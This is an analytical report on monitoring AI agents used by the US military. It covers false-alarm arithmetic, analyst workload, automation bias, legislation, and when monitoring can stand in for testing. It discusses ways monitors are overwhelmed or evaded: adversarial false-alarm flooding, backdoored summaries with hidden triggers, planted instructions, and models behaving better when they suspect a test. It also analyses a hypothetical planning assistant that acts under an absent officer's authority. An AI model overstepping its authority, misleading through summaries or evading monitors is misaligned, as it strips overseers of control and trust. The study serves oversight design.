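Delay matters more when operations move quickly. According to a Pentagon official cited by Fudan University, US forces in the war in Iran used Maven for strike missions involving 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, if a warning took ten days to pass between networks, Maven would be used on about 3,400 more targets before it arrived. How much of the Maven work involved a language model isn't public.

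### Logs from the tactical edge

Systems at the tactical edge, such as drones and forward command posts, may lose their connection for hours or weeks. OpenAI's cloud-only terms avoid one form of this problem, because a unit can't use the model without a connection. But the units most likely to lose their connection have the most reason to want a local model, which they would have to get from another vendor. A local model keeps its log on the device, which the enemy may destroy or capture.

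Suppose a brigade sends out 100 reconnaissance drones, each with a model on board, and 20 don't return. The 80 recovered logs show that two drones kept watching a target after an order to leave it. The total number that disobeyed could be from 2 to 22. The staff shouldn't assume that the missing drones behaved like the others, because the conditions that destroyed them, such as jamming and false sensor data, may also have affected what their models did. The recovered logs could easily make the model look better than it is.

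A drone can reduce this loss by sending a short alert when it breaks a fixed rule and storing the full log until it returns. A rule number, a time and a position fit into a few dozen bytes, which a poor radio link can often carry. The signal may reveal the drone's position, so a commander may forbid it on some missions. The alert also works only for failures that someone has written a rule for, so it would not flag a misleading summary.

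### What closed networks make easier

Classified networks also have advantages for monitoring. Every user is a known person with a clearance, whereas a public chatbot has anonymous users who try to provoke it. These networks normally keep strict logs of accounts and access, so a tripwire that relies on login records, like the planning assistant's, would work better there than in most companies. Outsiders have fewer ways to get hidden instructions to the model, although intercepted traffic and captured documents still come from the enemy and could contain them.

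The air gap limits damage too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to reach the public internet first, which they couldn't have done from a network with no connection to it. This protection requires the network to actually be disconnected, and Anthropic wrongly believed that its test environment was. An air gap also doesn't stop an agent from misusing systems on its own side of the gap, including the transport system that the planning assistant uses.

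These controls mainly establish who used a system and when. In the planning assistant's case, every account is genuine and the standing authority is valid. Discovering the disposition requires a record of the model's orders, reasoning and actions, which ordinary access logs may not include. Fudan University's analysis argues that the Pentagon's existing rules are too general for this. It calls for standards on which tasks need a log of inputs and outputs, which changes to safety settings staff must register, and which uses on classified networks need an independent audit. Until such standards exist, a commander should check what the log contains before relying on it.

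### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a US Senate bill, would make vendors report their models' worrying behaviour. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026, and it drew wider attention after Vincent reported on it on 8 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. There is no public sign that it has advanced since, so its requirements are not in force.

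Besides the $100 million threshold for Pentagon AI contracts, which also counts contracts a company is seeking, the bill sets a second condition. The company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did, which would bring in integrators that build on another company's model. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the regulations, which would set three deadlines:

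- every 90 days, contractors certify that the information they have given the department is still accurate and complete
- within 72 hours of discovery, they report national security incidents such as the theft of a model's weights
- within seven days of finding an issue material, they report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model

Only the third deadline bears on dispositions, and it could be useful. If a vendor learned from its commercial customers that a new model tended to exceed its authority, the department would hear about it and could warn each headquarters that uses the model. But the seven days start only when the vendor decides the issue is material. If that decision took two weeks, the planning assistant would handle 1,050 more tasks before the report was due, and the warning would still have to reach the assistant's network.

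The bill would do much less about failures that first appear on a classified network, where the department has the logs and the vendor may not. A matching duty for the department to send vendors declassified descriptions of failures would help fill this gap. But the bill is mainly aimed at espionage and sabotage. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks warned in a 7 October letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director that an insider at an AI company could steal a model's weights or plant a backdoor.

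The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require the department to document how it made decisions and selected targets, so that reviewers could examine them after an engagement. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that the bill would also require new reviews after significant changes to a weapon's AI capabilities. The documentation could help reviewers connect a bad strike with a misleading summary, provided the department kept what the model wrote as well as what the officer decided.

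## False alarms, hostile interference and analyst time

Once the right people can open a log, they still have to find the few entries that matter. A monitor can do the first search, but it also flags harmless entries, and someone has to check each flag. If real failures are very rare, that person will spend nearly all their time on false alarms, even with a good monitor.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the problem with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. Most people guess a much higher chance, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

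Axelsson then considered a civilian computer network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that each day it produced a million audit records and had two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. A monitor that caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would raise about 20 real flags and 10 false ones. If it flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be real.

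The detection rate has much less effect than the false-alarm rate on the share of alarms that are real. At the lower false-alarm rate, that share would be 66 per cent for a monitor that caught every intrusion and 58 per cent for one that caught only 70 per cent of them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the main limit on intrusion detection. He guessed the number of intrusions, and the monitors he reviewed are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare failure.

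### A million actions a day

In a hypothetical command, AI agents take a million actions a day, and one of those actions is truly bad. The monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On an average day it flags about 1,000 harmless actions and 0.9 bad ones. If *p* is the share of actions that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

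share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

About 0.09 per cent of alarms, or one in 1,100, are real. At ten minutes per alarm, the reviews take 167 hours a day, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for 21 analysts. Because the agents also work at weekends, the command would need about 29 analysts working five days a week. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million actions.

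With only ten analysts on duty, the command could review 480 alarms a day, and the backlog would grow by about 520 a day. After a week, a new alarm would wait more than seven days for review. The command could instead let every alarm stop the agent automatically. Under the cost rule for tripwires, that makes sense only if missing a real failure would do more than about 1,100 times as much harm as a false stop.

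A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is probably optimistic. Zhang and colleagues' deception probes missed more than 40 per cent of deceptive runs even when set to flag 2 per cent of honest ones. At that rate, with 16 actions per run, a million actions would make 62,500 runs and produce about 1,250 false alarms. Reviewing them would take 26 analysts.

Analysts' workload also depends on whether the monitor judges actions or sessions. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each. If the monitor flags a session whenever any action in it looks suspicious, it will flag about 950 harmless sessions a day, and an analyst may have to read 100 actions per flag instead of one. A monitor that judged each session as a whole, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per session, would raise ten false alarms a day. Nobody has shown publicly that a monitor can judge long military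 sessions that accurately.

The base-rate problem is worst for failures that nobody can write a precise rule for, such as a misleading summary. A precise rule, such as the one against filing requests under an absent officer's authority, avoids most of the problem.

### Reducing the number of reviews

The table shows how three remedies, and a combination of two of them, would change the result in the hypothetical command if analysts recognised every real failure they looked at.

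| Arrangement | Alarms reviewed per day | Chance of catching a bad action | Review time per day | Analysts on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 1,001 | 90% | 167 hours | 21 |
| Review the 100 riskiest alarms | 100 | 54% | 17 hours | 2 |
| Add a second automated stage | 51 | 81% | 8.5 hours | 1 |
| Monitor only consequential actions | 21 | 72% | 3.5 hours | Half of one analyst's time |
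| Monitor only consequential actions and add a second stage | 1 or 2 | 65% | 16 minutes | A small part of one analyst's time |

With risk-based sampling, the command ranks alarms by how suspicious each action looks and how much harm it could do, then reviews the top 100. The 54 per cent figure is based on the assumption that 60 per cent of the real alarms rank in the top 100. If analysts picked 100 alarms at random, their chance of catching the bad action would be 9 per cent.

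Ranking misses failures that look minor. Each of the drifting maintenance agent's deferred inspections would rank near the bottom. A few random checks would show what the ranking tends to overlook, but they would seldom catch very rare failures. If analysts checked 100 of the million actions at random each day, they would find a bad one about once in 27 years.

In a second automated stage, a slower and more capable model reviews each alarm with more context. The table assumes that this model dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones. It can't catch a failure that the first stage missed, and it adds delay. The assumed 95 per cent is optimistic if the two models make similar mistakes. If the second model dismissed only half the false alarms, the command would still need ten analysts.

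The command could also monitor only consequential actions, such as filing requests, changing permissions or sending messages outside the headquarters. In the table, these make up an assumed 2 per cent of all actions and 80 per cent of the bad ones. The command would then monitor almost no advice. Writing a summary probably wouldn't count as consequential, so the monitor would never check the summary that left out the observer's doubt about a family in the house. It would also skip small, authorised steps that add up to serious harm.

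If the command monitored only consequential actions and added a second stage, about four in ten alarms would be real, and one analyst could check them all quickly. But the command would miss more than a third of the bad actions.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes setting a waiting time before responding to an alarm. In a simple version for agents, analysts would review an agent only after its second alarm in a day. If 10,000 agents took 100 actions each, about 47 would reach two false alarms by chance, so the workload would fall by roughly 95 per cent. An agent that misbehaved repeatedly would stand out, but the planning assistant, which overstepped once, would probably never be reviewed.

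There is no agreed way to choose among these arrangements. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, and name difficulty hiring people with AI skills as a general obstacle.

### The scale of military use

GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by about the start of July, according to Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI anywhere in the department before its launch (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, puts the weekly number slightly higher.

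None of these figures shows how many agents are in regular use or how much they do. If each of the 100,000 agents took ten actions a day, they would take the million actions in the example. If 2 million people each sent ten prompts a week, that would add nearly 2.9 million items a day. At the same false-alarm rate, the prompts alone would occupy about 60 analysts, more than the 45 civilian posts that DOT&E had in January. Much of this traffic is presumably office work in which a failure does little harm, so light sampling may be enough. That will be less true if the portal moves to higher classification levels, as Stanley plans.

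Accounts of the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign usually cite 1,000 targets, but they differ on what the AI did. War on the Rocks says Central Command generated and prioritised these targets using Claude within Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report, also gives 1,000 as the number of strikes. It says Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, with coordinates and an order of importance. The figure of 1,000 is therefore more reliable as a count of strikes than of AI-generated targets. Defense One (2026) also cautions against overstating the role of Claude, which is one part of Maven.

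At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets against their sources takes 167 hours, the same as reviewing the 1,000 false alarms. Planners can spread this work over weeks if the list exists before the war, as some of this one did, but they can't do that for targets the system finds during the fighting. According to War on the Rocks, Project Maven says it has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, ten-minute checks would keep 167 people busy at once, and a single officer handling every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

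*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) suggests that the department has plenty of people who know the software, but most of them presumably have work other than checking its output. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but he didn't give a figure.

Army Cyber Command is more cautious. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check its agents' work every day and that all of it has a human in the loop. The command expects to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Nobody outside the command can tell how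 strong that evidence is without knowing how many actions the agents have taken and how many oversteps the daily checks would catch.

The same article reports that the Army's AI system for monitoring its networks detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, which matches the detection rate in the hypothetical command. The article doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the system needs two analysts or two hundred.

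### People looking for rare failures

The calculations so far assume that an analyst recognises a real failure on sight. Experiments suggest that people often miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. When tools were rarer, the volunteers were quicker to decide that a picture contained none.

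In the hypothetical command, only one alarm in 1,100 is real. If analysts missed 30 per cent of real failures, reviewing every alarm would catch 63 per cent of bad actions instead of 90. If the command limited monitoring to consequential actions and added a second stage, four alarms in ten would be real. Analysts might then miss only about 10 per cent, and the command would catch about 58 per cent of bad actions. The first arrangement would catch slightly more but take about 600 times as many hours. The comparison is rough because reviewing a log for ten minutes is very different from glancing at a picture. But it suggests that a command could gain more from cutting false alarms than from hiring analysts to read them. Planting improper requests, as airports plant threats, would also help by making failures less rare.

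Analysts may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and in the hypothetical command 99.9 per cent are false.

Automation bias is the opposite mistake of trusting a machine too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it.

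A monitor could easily cause both problems. The analysts learn that its alarms are usually false, while the officers who use the assistant learn that no alarm means no problem. The officers will nearly always be right, but that is weak evidence that the monitor works. If one action in a million is bad, they would be right 999,999 times out of a million even with the monitor switched off.

Inexperience may make this worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. Over-reliance on AI was most common among people who knew a little about it and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers. Still, if Stanley's figures are right, most GenAI.mil users started using AI at work only recently, so many of them probably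 know only a little about it.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war may have involved automation bias, but the evidence is incomplete. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170 deaths. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. Outdated intelligence in a target file would be an ordinary error rather than a disposition, though a monitor that compared targets with recent imagery might catch a bad target from either cause.

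Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks also matter for monitoring, because nobody can calculate how many mistaken strikes the monitor flagged unless someone finds out which strikes were mistakes.

### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Even a correct alarm achieves nothing if the person who receives it doesn't pass it on. Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he posted classified information on Discord, an online chat service. In December 2023, the Air Force inspector general published an investigation into how his unit had handled him.

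People around Teixeira had noticed warning signs. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence he didn't need for his job. In January 2023 another member of the unit saw him reading such material again. The inspector general found that three people understood their duty to report what they knew to security officials but intentionally didn't. Some feared the officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

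The unit also had no system for monitoring what people printed, and staff on night shifts could be alone for hours in a room full of top-secret material. But the best evidence came from people who saw Teixeira's behaviour, so a better detector would not have fixed the main problem. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks.

The case is military but concerns a person, not an AI system. It also looks much clearer in hindsight because the investigation started from a known leaker. Other airmen may have taken notes or read too widely without leaking anything, and the findings don't show how many. If hundreds did, a supervisor could reasonably have assumed that Teixeira was probably harmless too.

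A headquarters could repeat this mistake with its planning assistant. One planner sees it use another officer's authority and adds a line to its instructions. On a later shift, a second planner sees something similar and does the same. Neither reports it, because each thinks that the problem is solved and that an investigation might lead to the loss of a useful tool. The instructions improve, but nobody learns that the assistant has overstepped twice. The headquarters could require staff to report every overstep to one person outside the team, even if they have already fixed the problem.

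### How an enemy can make the numbers worse

An enemy who can't defeat a monitor may still overload the people who run it. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) warns that hostile queries and inputs can raise the cost of monitoring, "thus weaponizing the very function meant to detect malicious activity". It also warns that attackers may flood a system with misleading data to influence its outputs.

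Changed inputs can make normal behaviour look odd. Suppose an enemy cuts two main supply routes, and the planning assistant starts to request unusual vehicles from unfamiliar depots at strange hours. Every request is sensible and approved, but a monitor that learned what was normal in peacetime flags many of them. If its false-alarm rate across the command rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the reviews need about 63 analysts instead of 21. If the command still has only 21, and they choose which alarms to review at random, the chance of catching a bad action falls from 90 to 30 per cent. The command could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real failures. The enemy may not have intended any of this, since war changes a system's inputs anyway.

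An enemy can use up analysts' time by deliberately causing false alarms. Each one may take the enemy almost no effort or money to cause, but it takes the command ten minutes to review. If the enemy can cause 500 extra alarms a day, reviewing them takes 83 hours, which is a day's work for more than ten additional analysts. If the command has no analysts to spare, a real alarm has only a two-in-three chance of being reviewed that day, and the enemy can choose the day.

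The US Army plans to use a similar tactic against attackers. The Vanguard USA reports on a proposed effort to lure them away from important systems so that they use up their computing budget elsewhere.

Analysts could dismiss a whole category of noisy alarms at once, but one of those alarms might indicate a real failure. An overwhelmed command might also stop monitoring altogether. The department's guide lets the officials who authorise systems accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system in some cases, if they document and justify the decision.

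Poisoned data and hidden triggers affect the base rate. The backdoor that hides an armoured brigade, for example, does so only after eight months of complete summaries. At 1,000 false alarms a day, the analysts review about 240,000 before the first real one. By then they reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too. Axelsson mentions old security advice that guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore a real one.

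A triggered failure could be easier to find if it affects many summaries at once. If the backdoor affected 200 summaries in one night and the monitor caught 90 per cent of them, about 15 per cent of that night's alarms would be real. Even analysts who read only one alarm in ten would see about 18 real ones. But a monitor that checks only the summaries would catch far fewer, because the affected summaries look complete, and an enemy may need only one false summary to hide a brigade for a night.

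### Telling attack, drift and disposition apart

After an analyst confirms that an alarm is real, someone has to find out what caused the failure. Axelsson notes that treating each event as either an intrusion or not is a simplification, because there are several kinds of intrusion and some are harder to detect than others. AI agents can also fail without any intruder being involved.

If the planning assistant files another request under an absent officer's authority, the log will show the account, the time and the request. These would look the same whether the cause was an attack, drift in the assistant's inputs or the assistant's own disposition.

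| Possible cause | Further evidence that would point to it | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: a supply report contains hidden instructions from an enemy | The assistant stops overstepping when staff rerun the session without that report | Isolate the source of the report and look for other sessions that used it |
| Drift: the duty roster has changed format, so the assistant thinks the officer is on shift | The roster that the assistant received was misleading | Correct the roster feed and check other tools that use it |
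| Disposition: the assistant tends to put speed ahead of approval | It oversteps again with clean inputs and an accurate roster | Restrict or replace the model wherever it is in use |

A wrong diagnosis can let the real problem continue. If the staff treats a disposition as an attack, it may spend days searching for an intruder while the same model oversteps in other headquarters. If it treats an attack as drift, it may correct the roster and leave the enemy's instructions in place. OpenAI's responders made a related mistake in June when they took a real warning for an expected part of a cybersecurity test. Defenders can also mistake an AI system's normal activity for an attack, which is partly why the department's guide recommends agreements between connected systems.

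Getting the further evidence takes much longer than ten minutes. Because the assistant's responses vary, one clean rerun is weak evidence. If the assistant oversteps in one rerun out of ten, the staff needs about 30 clean reruns without the suspect report to be reasonably confident that the report made the difference. The assistant may also recognise a rerun as a test. A written record of its reasoning could shorten the search if, for example, the record quotes the hidden instruction, but it may be brief or missing.

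The causes can also combine. For example, an enemy's false report of an approaching column might prompt the assistant to skip approval. Blocking the report would deal with this case, but the assistant might skip approval again the next time a column really was approaching.

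## When monitoring evidence can replace test evidence

Late alarms, false alarms and missing logs are reasons not to rely on monitoring. But tests also have serious weaknesses, and a commander may have to choose between a system that nobody has tested properly and no system.

### The case for substitution

Only real use tests a model under fully realistic conditions. Testers can imitate jamming, fatigue and deadlines in a trial, but a language model may recognise the imitation, and the officers taking part know they will go home afterwards. Models also change faster than testers can certify them, whereas monitoring always produces evidence about the current model.

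Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a counter-drone system would save two soldiers a week, and its remaining tests would take six months. Waiting would mean about 52 more deaths. If there is a one in ten chance that the tests would find a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, testing would save ten lives on average. On those figures, it is better to field the system now and monitor it closely. However, the one in ten is a guess about an untested system, and if the chance were six in ten, it would be better to wait.

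Hegseth made the general case in a speech to defence industry leaders on 7 November 2025. "We need to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth announces weapons acquisitions overhaul 'to operate on a wartime footing'*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes him as calling an 85 per cent solution today "infinitely better than an unachievable 100 percent solution". The law firm Steptoe similarly argues that the existing approval system doesn't suit technologies like AI that developers constantly update.

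Hegseth was talking about weapons buying in general, and his argument works best for risks that fall on the buyer. Sceptics cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* worry that the department may buy things that never mature, or pay for several programmes where one would do, which are mostly risks to budgets and schedules. If a staff skips a test of whether its planning assistant stays within its orders, the risk falls on the operation, and Hegseth wants to reduce operational risk.

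The 85 per cent figure also suits performance better than dispositions. A radio with 85 per cent of its planned range is still useful, but a planning assistant that waited for approval in 85 per cent of its 50 daily tasks would act without approval seven or eight times a day.

### The case against, and a middle view

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the Pentagon's contracts with four frontier model developers in an interview with DefenseScoop. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the contracts allowed, and that the four commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. She accepts that some experiments and research projects may not need such checks, but argues that an independent assessment of the vendor's claims has always been a core requirement for critical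 systems.

One of Khlaaf's examples supports monitoring as well as testing. Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed the model's standing instructions. A thorough test before the change could have missed this, while anyone reading Grok's posts would have noticed, but only after they were published. By the time monitoring caught a similar fault in a military model, the model might already have advised someone.

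Browne and Bailey, who work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, want an AI system to pass readiness gates before fielding. They also want plans for continuous monitoring, because a system that was ready when fielded "can become 'un-ready' later". They acknowledge that extensive testing slows deployment, but consider the delay worthwhile given the possible consequences of a failure in combat. Rao and colleagues take a similar view of civilian systems.

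There is also little research on how to keep evidence current. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether a system's validity lasts over time. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they suggest that a commander who dropped testing would be relying on one of the less developed parts of the field.

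*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) distinguishes monitoring how a system behaves from assurance, which means deciding whether the system may stay in use. The paper comes from an assurance company and tests its framework on facial recognition, so it is weak evidence about military practice, but the distinction is still useful. A headquarters that records every time its assistant oversteps, but has never agreed how many oversteps would end the assistant's use, has monitoring without assurance.

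### Four conditions

These positions are easier to reconcile for a particular failure than for AI systems in general. A test before fielding can prevent the first serious harm. Monitoring can do the same job only if four conditions hold:

- **Trace:** the failure leaves something that the monitor can detect. Otherwise the monitor records the failure as normal operation, and the staff's confidence grows when it should fall.
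- **Time:** someone or something can stop the failure before it does serious harm.
- **Reversal:** the staff can undo the harm from failures that the monitor misses.
- **Independence:** whatever makes the model fail doesn't also make the monitor fail.

Reversal is necessary because no monitor catches everything in time. Independence is the easiest condition to overlook because a monitor can perform very well on ordinary failures and still miss those the model is least able to avoid.

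The table applies the conditions to three uses. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | Office drafting | Intelligence summaries | Weapons engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Usually, in the draft itself | Only if someone compares the summary with its sources | Often incomplete, because the target or the device may not survive |
| Time | Yes, if a person reads the draft before sending it | Hours or days for a weekly report, minutes for a strike | Rarely, except where software checks a fixed limit before firing |
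| Reversal | Usually, with a correction | Only until someone acts on the summary | No |
| Independence | Fairly good if the writer knows the subject | Poor if a similar model does the checking | Poor if the monitor uses the same sensors |

Monitoring can replace much of the pre-deployment test for most office drafting. If an assistant writes a misleading memo about parking, the officer who asked for it will probably notice, and if the memo goes out anyway, the officer can send a correction. Personnel reports are an exception. If an assistant described some soldiers slightly more warmly than others, each report would look fair on its own, and a promotion board might act on the reports long before anyone compared the few hundred needed to detect the bias.

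Whether monitoring can replace testing for intelligence summaries depends on how the summaries are used. For a weekly background report, an intelligence cell could reasonably skip a full new trial after each update if a separate monitor compared every summary with its sources and the cell had time to correct the report. The officer reviewing the file on the house with washing on its roof has ten minutes, which is too little time to correct the summary, and a strike would be irreversible. Evidence from weekly reports wouldn't justify using the same model for strikes.

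Weapons engagement does not meet the reversal condition, and often fails the others too. A geofence or an interlock helps with time but not with the choice of target. A commander who expects missiles that night might still field an untested interceptor, and might be right to. The justification would be the danger of having no interceptor, and monitoring would add very little to it.

### What a clean record can prove

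Two papers from 1993 explain why a record without failures establishes little when the required failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. That limit corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers running a single copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait about 114 years for the first failure. A reliable estimate requires more than one failure, so the testing would take even longer.

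Few military language models need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while simple designs are better for avoiding faults. By the 3/*n* bound, a planning assistant that is allowed to overstep once in 1,000 tasks needs 3,000 clean tasks, or 60 days at 50 tasks a day. But some of the systems that can do the most harm act too rarely for monitoring to produce much evidence. A ship's air-defence system might fire in combat only 12 times in its life, and even if all 12 engagements went well, its failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

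Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies about the future. If *t*₀ is the time a system has run without failure, and *a* and *b* describe what the assessor believed beforehand, the probability of a further time *t* without failure is

R(*t*) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The assessor needs strong evidence from another source to justify much more confidence.

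Finding and fixing faults in use brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units after 40 failures, which took a total of 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 130 failures, which took 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing therefore raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity.

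A history of good updates is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If the assessor started with no knowledge of the method, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After four trouble-free updates of the planning assistant, that is five in six, which is too low for the staff to treat the fifth update as safe on that record.

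The independence condition is even harder to establish with data. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, which undercut engineers' long-held hope that one version could catch another's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The observer's remark about washing may also be hard for both the summarising model and a second model that checks its work.

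Shared failures can stay hidden for a very long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true figure might be once in 10 million hours, and 100 years of testing would probably not reveal the difference. Planting failures is a quicker way to check a monitor, but it shows only how the monitor handles the failures someone thought to plant.

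### Why the first weeks are the riskiest

Suppose the planning assistant is either a careful model, which oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, or a careless one, which oversteps once in 100. One staff has little test evidence and considers the two equally likely. Another has good test evidence and is 98 per cent sure that it has the careful model. Both staffs become more confident that the model is careful as it completes more tasks without overstepping.

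| Clean tasks so far | Chance of an overstep in the next 100 tasks, with little test evidence | The same chance with good test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 1.4% | 1.0% |

In the first two days, the staff with little test evidence is about 14 times as likely to see an overstep as the other staff. If ten days pass without one, the difference between the two staffs is small. Weak test evidence therefore matters most at the beginning, when the staff also has the least practice at noticing problems.

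The staff with little evidence needs about 390 clean tasks, or eight days, to become 98 per cent sure, but there is a 51 per cent chance that the assistant oversteps before completing them. A trial of 390 tasks would provide the same confidence with the same chance of an overstep, but an overstep in a trial wouldn't move any fuel. This holds only if the assistant behaves the same way in a trial as in the field. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the trial provides weaker evidence, which is the best reason to want evidence from real use as well.

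Real assessors don't know that a model must be one of two kinds. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore considers every set of prior beliefs that fits the evidence and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars, combining limited prior knowledge with a record of failure-free driving. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses it to find the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

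Suppose testing makes the staff 90 per cent confident that the assistant oversteps at most once in 10,000 tasks, and the commander wants to be confident that the rate is no more than one in 1,000. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* the rate it refers to and *b* the commander's limit, the worst-case confidence after *n* clean tasks is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*)

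This worst case places all of the staff's doubt on a rate just above the limit, where clean tasks remove it most slowly. If the staff starts out 90 per cent confident, it needs about 2,700 clean tasks, or 53 days, to reach 99 per cent confidence. Starting from 50 per cent takes 102 days, and starting from 10 per cent takes 151. If *θ* is zero, confidence stays at zero no matter how many clean tasks are recorded. By this strict standard, monitoring can add to earlier evidence but can never replace all of it.

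That evidence can come from a system's design as well as from a trial. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that road testing supports much stronger claims when a self-driving car's design already gives good reason to expect safety, for example because a separate safety subsystem is simple enough to verify by ordinary means. The gateway that blocks requests under an absent officer's authority could provide similar evidence for the planning assistant, though only for oversteps that pass through it.

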